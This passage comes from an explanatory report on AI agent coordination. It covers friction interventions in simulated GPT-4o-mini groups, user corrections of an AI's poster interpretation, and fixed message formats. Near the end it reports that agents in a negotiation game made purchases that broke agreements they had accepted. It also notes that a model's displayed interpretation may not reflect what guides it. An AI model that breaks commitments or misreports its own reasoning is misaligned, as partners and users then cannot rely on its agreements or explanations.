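A record of what everyone has accepted is little help if they have accepted something false. *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (Nath, Graff and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that looks for contradictory beliefs delaying a task and prompts the group to reconsider them. The researchers call this prompt a friction intervention.

*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) tested such interventions in simulated groups. In one task, the group sees four cards, such as D, A, 4 and 7, and has to decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. People often choose the 4, though no letter behind it could break the rule.

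In a sample conversation from Nath and colleagues' 2026 summary of the study, the intervening agent asks whether checking the 4 would reveal anything important about vowels. The group then decides to turn over A and 7. The agent doesn't state the answer, but its question is a strong hint.

Each group member was a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini. The intervening agent was a small Llama model that Nath and colleagues trained in six ways, mostly on interventions that GPT-4o wrote and scored. Their preferred method compares a good intervention with a bad one twice, once with a description of the group's disagreement and once without. Groups with an agent trained this way solved the card task 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 35 to 42 per cent for the other methods.

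Groups with four of the other five agents reached slightly more agreement on average but solved the task less often. An agent that only maximised agreement could therefore make a group worse at the task.

In a second test, Nath and colleagues told the group members to acknowledge each intervention without acting on it. Success with the preferred method rose to 52.6 per cent. The researchers take this as evidence that its interventions still work when a group resists them. But the groups did at least as well when told not to act on the advice, so the advice may not be what helps them. The published results include no groups without an intervening agent, so it is unclear whether interrupting a group works better than leaving it alone. Nath and colleagues say the next step is to run experiments with people.

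### Repairing an interpretation before using it

The card task has a right answer, but many requests don't. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) discusses a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person asking may imagine bold shapes and very little text, while the AI system produces bright colours and cartoons. Both are reasonable interpretations of the request, so the partners can't settle the matter by checking which box is correct, as Anna and Ben can with their grid.

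Subramonyam and colleagues propose that the system should show its interpretation, including which features it is considering, what it has chosen for each and which matter most. The person could then correct the interpretation instead of asking for one new poster after another. They list more than 30 kinds of correction, which they call alignment moves. For example, the person might supply a missing fact (children will see the poster from across a school hallway), suggest another way to think about the poster (as something for a children's museum rather than a birthday party) or change a priority directly (readability over novelty).

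The system could also start a repair itself. For example, it might say that it has been taking "professional" to mean visually restrained and ask whether the user cares more about authority and clarity.

No experiment has yet tested any of this. Subramonyam and colleagues apply the moves to problems that users reported with three existing tools, but they say they do not know whether differing interpretations caused those problems or whether the moves would fix them. They also designed the framework for people working with AI, so using it between two agents goes beyond its original purpose.

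Subramonyam and colleagues acknowledge that a displayed interpretation may not match what guides the model. If a user changes "bright" to "muted" in the display, the next poster might still be bright. This would be easy to test by changing one feature at a time and checking whether only that feature changes in the poster.

### Fixing the format in advance

Designers can avoid some of these repairs by fixing a message format before the agents start. For the maze, they could require agents to give every position as a row counted from the top and a column counted from the left. The two copies of grok-3 that used (1,2) for different boxes would then not have needed to negotiate a scheme. In relay inference, o3 set a similar convention in its opening message, but only for one game. A fixed format would cover every game and every partner that adopted it.

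An experiment with much simpler agents suggests how much a format can help. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), self-interested agents learned to divide items fairly when they could exchange proposals directly, but they negotiated less well when they had to communicate through symbols with no set meaning. Those agents learned to communicate from scratch, so the result may not carry over to language models that already share English.

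Every agent has to adopt the format beforehand, which is easy when one company runs them all and harder when they belong to different users. An agent that meets one that hasn't adopted the format still needs a way to establish common ground in ordinary language.

A fixed format also does not make agents keep their promises. In the negotiation game, agents already submitted their purchases in a fixed format, which the program read correctly, but some purchases still broke the agreement. A program could record a split once both agents accept it, then reject any purchase that exceeds it. Yao and colleagues recommend this general kind of support but have not tested it.

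A format defines only the meanings its designers specified. For example, a poster order form could include a box for style, and the person and the AI system could both write "playful" in it while imagining different posters.
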